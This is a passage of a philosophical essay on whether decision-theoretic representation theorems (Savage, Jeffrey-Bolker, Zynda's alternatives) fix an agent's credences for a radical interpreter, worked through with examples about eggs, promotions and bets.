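Gaifman and Liu point out that John reasons in the opposite direction, forming his preferences from how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer. This is no objection to using the theorem for interpretation, since the interpreter wants to work backwards from his preferences. But she needs preferences that John may never have formed.

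### Acts that nobody could perform

When we measured the utility of a six-egg omelette, we offered it to John for certain, so he would get it even in the state where the sixth egg is rotten. An act that has the same consequence in every state is a constant act, and Savage's proof needs one for every consequence. Gaifman and Liu accept that John could imagine a miracle that turns five good eggs and a rotten one into a six-egg omelette. But he would also have to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options. Gaifman and Liu had already noted in *Context-dependent Utilities* that the problem affects even the simple cases Savage used to illustrate his theory.

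The economist Robert Aumann made a related objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Bradley illustrates the difficulty with someone who prefers £100 to a case of wine, but would prefer the wine if inflation were high. These preferences violate state independence, which we can restore by describing the consequence more fully, as "£100 when inflation is low". But then the constant act has to deliver "£100 when inflation is low" even in states where inflation is high, which makes no sense. If we describe consequences fully enough to stop their value varying with the state, they can't occur in every state.

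Savage replied that a consequence is ultimately an experience, whose value should not depend on its cause. He also compared the impossible acts to "construction lines in geometry", which help with a proof without being part of the figure. Bradley finds neither reply persuasive. He generally prefers being amused to being sad, but not if a close friend has just died. For someone considering life insurance, one consequence is being dead while the policy pays out. It is hard to see what preference that person could have about being dead in a state in which they are alive.

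The problem is worse for radical interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that if satisfying Savage's axioms is part of what it is to have beliefs, then anyone who has beliefs must have preferences about impossible acts. An interpreter also can't observe anyone choosing a physically impossible act. She could describe the act, but an agent who thinks it impossible may have no preference about it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions one such act, which brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's theory, the subject of the next section, doesn't require agents to rank acts of this kind.

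Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent prefers one to the other. In John's case these could be getting £10 and getting nothing. The derivation of his credences used only these two prizes anyway. For the utility of a six-egg omelette, we now offer him the omelette only where it is possible:

- the omelette if the egg is good, and nothing otherwise;
- £10 if the egg is good and the draw produces one of the tickets from 1 to 50, and nothing otherwise.

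If he is indifferent between the bets, and his credence in the second condition is 0.45, both bets have expected utility 4.5. Since his credence that the egg is good is 0.9, the omelette has utility 4.5/0.9 = 5, as before. The result covers only acts with finitely many consequences. Gaifman and Liu think this is all a theory of human decisions needs.

This removes the miraculous omelette, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that even two constant acts are too many. Suppose Karla thinks there is some chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone. She would need to consider an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. An act that pays her £10 doesn't qualify, because the money is worth nothing to her if she is dead. The interpreter could leave the meteorite out of the list of states, but then the interpreter could not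 attribute to Karla any credence that it will strike, even if Karla is digging a bunker.

### The interpreter's choice of states and outcomes

Even if John could rank every function from states to consequences, we would still need to know how he understands his options, as we did with Ramsey's gambles. When he reaches for the saucer, he may think rotten eggs are harmless and just want to look at the yolk. Bradley notes that we could find out by describing the options to him, but if we rely on language, we might as well ask him what he prefers. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the theory is therefore inaccessible to a radical interpreter, as well as being inapplicable to ordinary agents. The modeller chooses the sets of states, consequences and acts, and the physical facts about John might not reveal whether he divides up the situation in the same way.

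Savage thought it ridiculous to expect anyone to plan a whole life in advance, so in practice people apply the theory to what he called small worlds, like the kitchen with its one doubtful egg. He said that he could not formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds and doubted that complete general principles existed. He wanted to infer preferences from decisions rather than from introspection. To tell indifference from a slight preference, we can add a small bonus to one act and see whether the agent then chooses it, but he admitted that this test assumes we already know what she would regard as a bonus.

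The agent must also consider the states independent of her acts. If Ana thinks that carrying an umbrella keeps the rain away, "rain" and "no rain" are the wrong states for her, so the interpreter needs to know this belief before choosing the states. Bradley adds that Savage's method yields no credences about what the agent will do, since acts are not events. The interpreter also cannot assign both a credence and a utility to the same thing. Karla may expect a sunny day and also want one, but in Savage's framework sunshine has to be part of either a state or a consequence.

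### Utilities that vary with the state

Savage's uniqueness result holds only if each consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose Cleo's credence that she will stay well this year is 2/3, and her credence that she will fall ill is 1/3. Because treatment is expensive, money is worth twice as much to her if she is ill. If u is a standard measure of the value of a prize, let its utility be 0.75u if she is well and 1.5u if she is ill. The contributions of the two states to expected utility are then

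2/3 × 0.75u = 0.5u and 1/3 × 1.5u = 0.5u

An agent with credence 1/2 in each state and utility u in both would have exactly the same preferences as Cleo. Cleo satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and his method gives her a unique but incorrect credence of 1/2 in falling ill.

State independence allows such cases, because it requires only that Cleo rank the prizes in the same order whether she is well or ill, and she always prefers more money to less. Bradley shows that for any agent who satisfies the axioms, we can multiply the credence in each state by a positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number, as long as the new credences add up to 1. With finitely many states, we can make all the credences equal. For example, we could say that John has a credence of 0.5 that the egg is good, but that every consequence matters nine times as much to him if it is. This would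 explain all his choices as well as a credence of 0.9 does.

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane make a similar point with two currencies. In a simplified version of their example, a pound will be worth either one dollar or two dollars tomorrow. An agent who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between getting $10 in the first case and getting $10 in the second. An interpreter who treats a dollar as having constant value concludes that her credence in each case is 1/2. A second interpreter offers prizes in pounds and finds that she is indifferent between getting £20 in the first case and getting £10 in the second. He treats a pound as having constant value, so he concludes that her credence is 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Both interpreters apply the theorem correctly to the same preferences, and each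 finds exactly one credence function. Schervish and colleagues conclude that the probability is unique only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant. They argue that a puzzle about small worlds, which Savage himself had found, has the same source.

An interpreter could insist on utilities that do not vary, but this would be a convention. It would misdescribe Cleo if she really has a credence of 1/3 in falling ill. If we deny that there is any fact about her credence beyond what the convention gives us, we still have to choose between conventions, as the example of the currencies shows.

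### Extra observations that restore uniqueness

To find Cleo's credences, we need to know how much more money is worth to her when she is ill. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind 1983) proposes that we also consult her preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. We might ask her to suppose that she is as likely to fall ill as not. If she would then give up £2 in health for £1 in illness, money is worth twice as much to her when she is ill. She actually gives up £1 in health for £1 in illness, so she must think good health twice as likely as illness. The paper's axioms require her actual and hypothetical preferences to be consistent with each other in this way.

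But suppose Cleo cannot put aside her optimism, and still treats illness as having a probability of only 1/3 when we ask her to imagine 1/2. Then she exchanges one for one in the hypothetical case too. We conclude that money is worth the same to her in both states and that her credence in illness is 1/2, and nothing in her preferences reveals the mistake. The underlying problem, according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), is that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique result. Karni and Schmeidler designed a system that does guarantee one.

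*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) presents an improved version. Besides her preferences among acts, Cleo now has preferences among lotteries that determine both her state and her prize. For example, a lottery might give her an even chance of being ill with £10,000 or well with nothing. Her preferences among lotteries that make illness more or less likely let us put the value of money in illness and in health on a single scale. If she ranks the prizes within each state the same way for acts and for lotteries, only one credence function fits, at least for the states in which she cares what prize she gets. Schervish and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem that relies on hypothetical acts of this kind. Nobody can offer Cleo such a lottery, so she has to imagine it, and we have to know that she accepts the chances we state.

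Jacques Drèze and, later, Karni looked for the missing information in something people really do, which is to take actions that change how likely the states are. Suppose Cleo believes that regular exercise would make illness less likely. We find out what she would accept in return for exercising, and how this depends on the sums she would receive in illness and in health. It turns out that if she exercises, a promise of £1 in illness is worth only half as much to her as before, and a promise of £1 in health is worth 1.25 times as much. The value of the money itself in each state has not changed, so these figures must reflect her credences. If p is her credence in illness without exercise, her credences with exercise are 0.5p in illness and 1.25(1 − p) in health. Since they have to add up to 1,

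0.5p + 1.25(1 − p) = 1

and therefore p = 1/3. The rival interpretation, on which p is 1/2, would give her credences of 0.25 and 0.625 if she exercised, which do not add up to 1.

This solution is attractive because Cleo can really choose whether to exercise. But it takes us outside Savage's framework, where acts cannot influence states. We must also assume that exercise does not change how much she values money in sickness or in health. And the method works only for events that she thinks she can influence, so we can't use it to find her credence that a volcano erupted last night on the other side of the world.

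### Redescribing outcomes

The preferences of many people violate the sure-thing principle, at least on the surface. The best-known example is due to the French economist Maurice Allais. One of 100 tickets determines the prize:

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–10 | Tickets 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| g | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| f′ | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
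| g′ | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The two acts in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 10, and the difference is the same in both pairs. So by the principle, anyone who prefers f to g should also prefer f′ to g′. Allais predicted that many people would prefer f to g but g′ to f′. Numerous experiments have confirmed this, and many participants stand by their choices when they learn of the conflict with the principle. Daniel Ellsberg's choices, discussed in a later section, also violate it.

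John Broome has defended the principle by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who chooses g and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and also regrets having turned down a certain million. If she chooses g′ and draws ticket 1, she has less to regret, because she would probably have got nothing anyway. If we include the regret in the outcome, the two pairs no longer differ in the same way, and the preferences are consistent with the axiom. Bradley thinks this helps the principle as a standard of rationality but makes it much harder to test as a description of how people choose.

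But we can do this for any behaviour, a problem that Broome and James Dreier have both discussed. For the man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, we can distinguish tea when he could have had coffee from tea when he could have had cocoa, and do the same for the other drinks. His three choices then involve six different outcomes, so they can't violate transitivity. Savage would still require him to rank the two kinds of tea, but we could never offer him that choice, because doing so would change the alternative to each cup. We can therefore fill in whatever ranking we need.

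Redescription therefore achieves variety but loses determinacy. Suppose John one day prefers a bet on the egg being good to a bet on 95 of the 100 tickets. We could conclude that his credence that the egg is good has risen above 0.95. But if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, we could also say that his credence is still 0.9 and that he enjoys winning money on eggs more than on tickets. Nothing he does could then force us to change the credence we assign him, just as nothing could under the uniform rule that gives everyone the same beliefs.

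Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Regret might pass this test. The mere fact that the alternative was cocoa probably would not, so the tea drinker's preferences remain intransitive. But to apply the test, the interpreter must know which differences make a preference rational before she can work out anyone's credences, and she cannot learn that from the preferences themselves. A more permissive test would let her distinguish two outcomes whenever the agent cares about the difference. She would then not have to judge his tastes, but she would have to know what he cares about, which is part of what she was trying to find out.

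## The Jeffrey-Bolker theory: fewer demands, but several credence functions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does not require agents to rank Savage's impossible acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), agents have preferences between propositions, such as "John makes an omelette" and "the sixth egg is rotten", and each proposition has both a credence and a utility. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the representation theorem. The theory demands less of agents than Savage's does, but several credence functions usually fit the same preferences, and these functions can differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

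### Preferences between pieces of news

In Jeffrey's sense, Bea prefers A to B if she would rather learn that A is true than that B is true. Jeffrey calls the utility of a proposition its desirability. To calculate it, we divide the proposition into the ways it could be true and average their desirabilities, weighting each by how likely Bea thinks it is if the proposition is true.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends, one of Savage's own examples of a consequence. Suppose that a swim without cramp has desirability 6 for Bea, a swim with cramp has −14, and she thinks that she has a 10 per cent chance of cramp if she swims. The desirability of a swim is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−14) = 4. If we write P for credence and V for desirability, the rule for any two incompatible propositions is

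V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The value of a swim with cramp also depends on Bea's beliefs, because she might or might not drown. Broome takes this as a strong objection to separating uncertain prospects from outcomes with a value of their own, though he allows that complete possible worlds might count as outcomes. Bolker's theory has no such outcomes. He assumes that the propositions form an atomless algebra. An algebra contains the negation of every proposition in it and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two. It is atomless if we can divide every proposition in it, except a contradiction, into narrower ones. So no proposition in the algebra picks out a single possible world.

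It also doesn't matter how we divide a proposition. We get 4 for Bea's swim whether we divide it by cramp or by the temperature of the water. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this partition invariance and considers it indispensable. Savage's formula is sure to work only if the states settle everything the agent cares about, which they rarely do in the small problems people face.

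### Bolker's axioms

Bolker requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous in a technical sense. He adds two axioms about disjunctions:

- *Averaging*: if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them in her ranking. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- *Impartiality*: suppose A, B and C are pairwise incompatible, and the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must also be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D", for every D incompatible with A and B.

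Averaging looks a little like the sure-thing principle but is much weaker, because Bolker never has to consider mixtures with arbitrary probabilities. Impartiality is easier to understand as a test of credence. Suppose Dora's employer is about to announce whether she will be promoted, stay where she is or lose her job. A promotion might take her to Leeds or to York, which she would like equally. We ask whether she would rather hear "Leeds or dismissal" or "York or dismissal". If promotion has desirability 1 and dismissal −8/3, and her credences are 0.3 in Leeds, 0.1 in York and 0.15 in dismissal, then the desirabilities are

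- Leeds or dismissal: (0.3 − 0.4) / 0.45 = −0.22
- York or dismissal: (0.1 − 0.4) / 0.25 = −1.2

She prefers the news about Leeds because it leaves her more hope of a promotion. If she were indifferent, she would have to consider Leeds and York equally likely. Impartiality ensures that we would reach the same conclusion with any other third proposition. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that explaining the axiom requires assuming expected utility, which the axiom is supposed to help derive, but he thinks Savage's fourth axiom is no better in this respect.

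As Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, averaging and continuity guarantee a numerical ranking of the propositions, but the numbers need not be averages based on a single probability function. Adding impartiality guarantees that they are.

### What the interpreter no longer needs

Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it makes no use of gambles, such as Broome's example of fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. "Promotion or dismissal" is a piece of news that Dora judges by her actual opinions about her employer, not a lottery that somebody has arranged for her.

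The interpreter also doesn't need constant acts or a division of the world into acts and states. If Ana thinks that carrying an umbrella keeps the rain away, the interpreter need not know this in advance. "Ana carries an umbrella" and "Ana carries an umbrella and it rains" are both propositions like any other, so she can also have credences about her own acts.

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) compares Bolker's theorem with a rival by Peter Fishburn. Unlike Bolker's, Fishburn's theorem requires there to be acts that make up for whatever else happens, even an asteroid that destroys all life.

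The Jeffrey-Bolker theory still requires complete preferences over an uncountable set of propositions, which no human has. Joyce replies that we should require only that an agent's actual preferences could be extended to a complete ranking without breaking the other axioms. The theory then applies to many more people. But if we can extend Dora's preferences in several ways, the extensions may yield different credences, so allowing more variety may reduce determinacy somewhat. The tea drinker with circular preferences remains uninterpretable, because no extension of those preferences is transitive.

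Which news an agent would welcome is also harder to observe than what she chooses. Broome discusses a game in which Bea and her twin each decide whether to be nice or nasty. Bea gets 5 if both are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only she is nasty and 0 if only she is nice. Suppose she cares only about her own payoff and is 90 per cent confident that her twin will do whatever she does. Then "I am nice" has desirability 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I am nasty" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. She would be pleased to learn that she will be nice. But being nasty gets her more whatever her twin does, and most people think that she should therefore be nasty. If she is, and we take her choice to reveal her preference in Jeffrey's sense, we will conclude that she is less than 64 per cent confident that her twin will act as she does.

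Broome concludes that the theory is better suited to valuing prospects than to choosing between acts. Joyce likewise rejects it as a theory of choice but keeps it as an account of rational belief and desire. An interpreter who starts from choices therefore needs a further theory of how the agent's desires lead to her acts.

### Several credence functions for the same preferences

Bolker also proved how far preferences determine credences and desirabilities. It is convenient to give the tautology ("Dora is promoted or she isn't") a desirability of 0, since it is no news at all. If P and V fit an agent's preferences, then so do

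P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × V(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + c × V(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c × V(X) positive for every proposition X in the algebra. Apart from changes in the unit of desirability, there are no other alternatives.

Suppose Dora's credences are 0.40 in promotion, 0.45 in no change and 0.15 in dismissal, and the desirabilities are 1, 0 and −8/3. The tautology has desirability 0.40 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 − 0.15 × 8/3 = 0, as required. With c = 0.25 we get the second pair of columns:

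| News | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Promotion or no change | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| No change | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Promotion or dismissal | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| No change or dismissal | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.8 |
| Dismissal | 0.15 | −2.67 | 0.05 | −8 |

Both interpretations rank the six pieces of news in the same order. But on the first, Dora thinks she will probably stay where she is rather than be promoted, and on the second she thinks the reverse. On the second she also fears dismissal more, which compensates for her thinking it less likely.

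This works because the product of credence and desirability is the same on both interpretations. It is 0.4 for promotion (0.40 × 1 = 0.50 × 0.8) and −0.4 for dismissal. The ranking is also the same, since V′ rises whenever V rises.

The value c = 0.25 is possible only if no proposition in the example has a desirability of −4 or lower, including narrower ones such as dismissal without a reference, because the new credence would be 0 at −4 and negative below that. If nothing in Dora's algebra is better than promotion or worse than dismissal, c can take any value between −1 and 0.375. Her credence in promotion could then be anything between 0 and 0.55. Her credence in no change is always 0.45, because no change is neutral.

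The post *probability is real and value is complex*, by Abram Demski, presents the same freedom geometrically, using an idea he attributes to Scott Garrabrant. We draw each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its probability times its desirability, so the arrow's slope is the desirability. If A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. We get Dora's second interpretation from her first by moving the tip of each arrow sideways in proportion to the arrow's height.

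Demski's example shows that opinions about evidence can change as well. A traveller doesn't know which of two paths she will take, or which of two worlds she is in. In one world the left path has value 1 and the right path −1. In the other, the left path has −0.5 and the right path 0.5. Each combination of path and world has probability 0.25, so her path is no evidence about which world she is in. Applying Bolker's formula with c = −0.5 changes her credence in the first world to 2/7 given that she goes left and 2/3 given that she goes right. She now seems to treat her choice of path as strong evidence about which world she is in, though she still prefers going left. When a reader found this correlation peculiar, Demski agreed, but said that it follows from the axioms and that theories such as Savage's are cheating when they rule it out.

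### Where the theory does settle comparisons of likelihood

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use this freedom to show that their trilemma applies to Jeffrey's theory. They consider two propositions that Karla finds desirable. One is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. They argue that Karla can surely think snow in Copenhagen more likely, but that her preferences do not settle whether she does. They make the same claim about any two logically independent propositions, unless Karla is almost certain that they are false or finds them almost neutral.

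This claim is too strong. If Karla doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions are equally desirable, so the formula multiplies both credences by the same factor and their order can't change. We could find the order by the method we used for Leeds and York. The example works only if she also cares about the snow, perhaps because she lives in London and loves sledging. Even then, the credences switch order only if the permitted values of c are large enough. But Dora's case shows that the theory sometimes fails to determine which of two propositions an agent thinks more likely, which is all the trilemma requires.

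Joyce introduces the term "manifest confidence ranking" for the comparisons that preferences settle. One proposition ranks at least as high as another if its probability is at least as high on every interpretation that fits the agent's preferences. Dora's manifest ranking puts Leeds above York, but does not compare promotion with no change. She could therefore think that promotion is more likely than no change, and also that no promotion is more likely than some change. These opinions violate the laws of probability, but we could not tell from her preferences that she holds them.

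### Unbounded desirabilities

If Dora's desirabilities have no upper limit, c can't be negative, because 1 + c × V(X) would be negative for a good enough X. If they have no lower limit, c can't be positive. If they have neither limit, c must be 0, and her credences are unique.

Having no best or worst proposition is not enough to fix c. If her desirabilities come as close as we like to 1 and −1 without reaching them, there is always something better and something worse, but c can still be anything from −1 to 1. Broome points out that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explains in intuitive terms what is special about unbounded preferences. Jeffrey does give an exact condition, but Broome finds it opaque. An interpreter could also never be sure that her preferences are unbounded, because any finite record of them fits a bounded scale.

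Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unbounded preferences and find it implausible that anyone would need them to have beliefs. Another objection comes from the St Petersburg paradox, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. If utility has no upper limit, the prizes can rise so fast that the game is worth more than any definite prize. Joyce concludes that unbounded preferences are irrational. Broome replies that in Jeffrey's theory we cannot build such a game by attaching whatever probabilities we like to good outcomes. This protects the theory from contradiction but does not show that unbounded preferences are any more common.

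A wide range of desirabilities narrows the range of possible credences. Suppose "no change" includes two remote and equally likely possibilities, a piece of luck with desirability 100 and a disaster with desirability −100. Then "no change" is still neutral, but c must lie between −0.01 and 0.01. Dora's credence in promotion must then lie between 0.396 and 0.404, so she must think promotion less likely than no change.

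### A separate ranking of confidence

Joyce's own repair is to give the agent a second ranking, which records whether she is at least as confident in one proposition as in another. He does not derive it from her preferences. Villegas proved in 1964 that if such a ranking satisfies de Finetti's conditions for comparative probability, a continuity condition, and a condition that we can always divide propositions further, then it fits exactly one probability function. We can then find the agent's credences without using her preferences.

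We could manage with much less. Suppose we know all of Dora's preferences, and also that she considers dismissal exactly as likely as some neutral event to which both of our interpretations give a credence of 0.15. Then her credence in dismissal must be 0.15, so c is 0 and all her other credences follow. One exact comparison between propositions that differ in desirability is always enough. So Joyce's repair can satisfy the part of the little input requirement that limits the amount of side information, but it violates the other part because the comparison is itself a belief.

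Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object on these grounds. They argue that the radical interpreter can't tell from the physical facts whether Karla has a confidence ranking or which of the remaining probability functions it matches. Joyce can answer that he never meant to reduce beliefs to preferences. He regards the attempt as a relic of behaviourism, and holds that rational belief must obey the laws of probability whatever the agent wants. His repair therefore helps us find out what Dora thinks, since we can ask her about likelihood, but it does not explain what makes it true that she thinks it.

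### Preferences between conditionals

In 1998, Richard Bradley proved that we can also obtain unique credences if the agent has preferences between indicative conditionals. He suggests, for example, that someone might rather learn "if there is chicken, it will come with white wine" than "if there is beef, it will come with beer".

To see how this could help, suppose that half of Dora's credence in promotion goes to promotion with a pay rise, which has desirability 2, and half to promotion without one, which has desirability 0. She then hears, "If you are promoted, you will get a rise." Assume that this does not change how likely she thinks promotion is. On our first interpretation, the value of the news is

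P(promotion) × V(promotion with a rise) + P(no promotion) × V(no promotion) = 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.4

On the second interpretation, promotion has credence 0.5 and promotion with a rise has desirability 2/1.5 = 1.33, so the conditional has desirability 0.5 × 1.33 − 0.4 = 0.27. If another piece of news has desirability 0.3 on the first interpretation, it has desirability 0.28 on the second. Dora would then rather hear the conditional on the first interpretation and the other news on the second, so we can tell from her preference which interpretation is wrong. The conditional distinguishes the interpretations because it combines the credence of one proposition with the desirability of another, as gambles did in Ramsey's and Savage's theories.

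Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that no choice could reveal such preferences. We can let Karla choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but not between the two conditionals. We could perhaps tell her that the cook has not yet chosen the dish and ask her which drink he should promise to serve with which dish, but this offers her a gamble again, and she must believe that he will keep his promise. Treating "if there is chicken, there is white wine" as short for "either there is no chicken or there is white wine" would not help either, because Jeffrey's theory already includes propositions of that form.

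Like Joyce, Bradley can reply that he had another purpose. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, he builds on Jeffrey's theory to advise agents with limited time and information, taking their understanding of the problem as given. People who deliberate can consult their preferences between conditionals without having to display them in a choice. And if preference is an attitude to news, preferring one conditional to another is not odd. This defends the preferences as part of a theory of rationality, but it does not give an observer a way to discover them.

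### Richness and austerity

So far we have judged the theory by what it requires of an interpreter. In the 2025 post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein judge it by whether it represents the world as the agent sees it. They propose two conditions. Richness requires a model to contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about her own acts and beliefs. Austerity requires it to leave out everything she considers impossible. They conclude that Savage's framework violates both conditions and that Jeffrey's satisfies both.

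Several readers objected in the comments. One argued that Savage's framework can be rich too, if we stretch the meanings of states, actions and consequences. He also suggested that Jeffrey's theory makes stronger demands, because the agent has to supply a more structured and theory-laden set of objects than a preference ordering. An interpreter faces the same difficulty in choosing Savage's states, because we may not be able to tell from Dora's behaviour how she distinguishes between possibilities.

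Another reader pointed out that an event can have probability 0 and still be possible, such as a physical constant having one exact value. Bolker's axioms exclude such events, because if A is better than B and B has probability 0, then "A or B" is as desirable as A, which violates averaging. Bolker therefore leaves propositions with credence 0 out of the algebra. But to do this, an interpreter must first know what the agent has ruled out, which is a fact about her beliefs, so this answer is in tension with the requirement of little input.

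A third objection concerned an agent who chooses between two envelopes on each of seven days and forgets each choice afterwards. After the first day, the money always goes into the envelope that she did not pick the day before. She has no way to randomise, so she presumably picks the same envelope every day and can win only on the first day. The reader argued that no credence in "the money is in envelope 1 today" would guide her well. The post's authors replied that richness requires a model to include the credences an agent has, whether or not they are sensible. This seems right for a theory of attribution, since people with confused beliefs still have those beliefs.

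### Is the remaining freedom just imprecision?

In the same discussion, the authors described the several probability functions as a built-in form of imprecision. If they are right, we could treat all the functions that fit Dora's preferences as one vague belief state, and the theory would satisfy determinacy. Bradley also defends imprecise credences, for agents who have not made up their minds.

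But the vagueness can appear where the agent's beliefs are not vague. Suppose Dora has tested a coin thoroughly and has a credence of exactly 0.5 that it will land heads. If nothing depends on the toss, heads is neutral for her, and every interpretation that fits her preferences gives it 0.5. Now she bets on heads. Winning has desirability 1 and losing −1, and nothing else she considers is better than winning or worse than losing. Since c can be anything between −1 and 1, her credence in heads could now be anything between 0 and 1. This range doesn't reflect real vagueness in her beliefs, because she didn't lose her opinion about the coin by betting on it.

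We might say instead that Dora has no opinions beyond those her preferences settle. Joyce considers this view and rejects it, because it would make an agent's ability to hold beliefs depend on how strongly she prefers good things to bad. Like Eriksson and Hájek, who give the example of a Zen monk, he thinks someone without desires can still have beliefs. Strangely, the view he rejects also implies that Dora has no opinion about whether promotion is more likely than no change before she considers the remote luck and the remote disaster. Once she starts to hope for the luck and dread the disaster, she does have an opinion, although she has learned nothing about her employer.

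## Why a uniqueness theorem does not by itself settle what an agent believes

Unlike Jeffrey's theory, Ramsey's and Savage's theorems leave exactly one probability function for any agent who satisfies their axioms, but this does not show that her preferences settle what she believes. When Savage's method gives John a credence of 0.9 that the sixth egg is good, this must be his credence if his credences obey the laws of probability, his utilities do not vary with the state, and he maximises expected utility. If he does not meet these conditions, other beliefs could have produced the same preferences. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, likewise points out that the standard theorems make strong assumptions about rationality, in particular that agents maximise expected utility.

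An interpreter who observes only behaviour must also work out John's preferences before applying any theorem. David Lewis's argument, discussed below, shows how much can go wrong at that stage.

### Nine times the probability plus one

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda showed that preferences that fit credences p under expected utility also fit credences that violate the laws of probability. In his example, the alternative credences are 9p + 1, which run from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a tautology. John's credence that the egg is good becomes 9.1, and his credence that it is rotten becomes 1.9. These add up to 11, but his credence that the egg is good or rotten is only 10.

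The alternative credences need their own rule of choice. For each event, we multiply the utility by the credence and then subtract the utility once. Breaking the egg into the bowl has utility 5 for John if the egg is good and −2 if it is rotten, so the two rules give

- expected utility: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.3
- the alternative rule: (9.1 × 5 − 5) + (1.9 × (−2) + 2) = 40.5 − 1.8 = 38.7

The second figure is nine times the first. This is true of every act, because (9p + 1) × u − u = 9p × u, so the two rules always rank John's acts in the same order. If we put 9.1 and 1.9 into the usual formula instead, throwing the egg away would score 43.09 and breaking it into the bowl 41.7, but John prefers breaking it into the bowl.

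Alan Hájek took the example to raise the question of why we should privilege the description that uses probabilities. One answer is that 0.9 and 9.1 are the same degree of confidence on two scales. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly treats the limits of 0 and 1 as plausibly just a convention, because it is hard to explain why nobody should believe a proposition to degree 7 until we know what that would mean.

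*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends this answer by comparing credence with length. If we lay a 2-metre plank and a 3-metre plank end to end, we add the numbers to get the total length, 5 metres. But we could instead record a length of m metres as 10 to the power m. The planks would then measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply to get a total of 100,000. The planks themselves would be the same, though we would have to rewrite any physical law that mentions length. Zynda's rule of choice is a rewritten law of this kind. We can also translate statements about ratios. John thinks a good egg is nine times as likely as a rotten one. Zynda's numbers for these are 9.1 and 1.9, and if we subtract 1 from each, we get 8.1 and 0.9, the first of which is nine times the second.

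Zynda responded by counting as real only what all such descriptions have in common. On the usual reading, this leaves only the order in which an agent ranks propositions by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that we also need facts about how much more likely an agent thinks one thing is than another. For example, you would choose immediately between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because your credences in those two claims are closer together.

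I don't think this objection succeeds against agents who satisfy Savage's axioms, because their rankings include bets on lottery tickets. John thinks a good egg is exactly as likely as 90 of the 100 tickets and a rotten one exactly as likely as 10, so we can tell how far apart the two likelihoods are. The comparison with length suggests a different problem with Zynda's response. Addition has a clear meaning on the metre scale but not on the exponential scale, so a feature can be meaningful in one description without being common to all.

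### Overconfident but cautious

Some alternatives are harder to dismiss as changes of scale. Suppose John's credence in each event is the square root of the one Savage's method gives him. He is then about 95 per cent confident that the egg is good and about 32 per cent confident that it is rotten. But he evaluates acts cautiously. He takes the utility of an act's worse outcome and adds the difference between the two outcomes' utilities, multiplied by the square of his credence in getting the better one. For the bowl, this gives −2 + 0.9 × 7 = 4.3, which is also its expected utility on the standard description.

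| Description of John | Credence in good egg | Credence in rotten egg | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.91 |
| Zynda's alternative | 9.1 | 1.9 | 38.7 | 41.4 | 35.19 |
| Overconfident but cautious | 0.95 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.91 |

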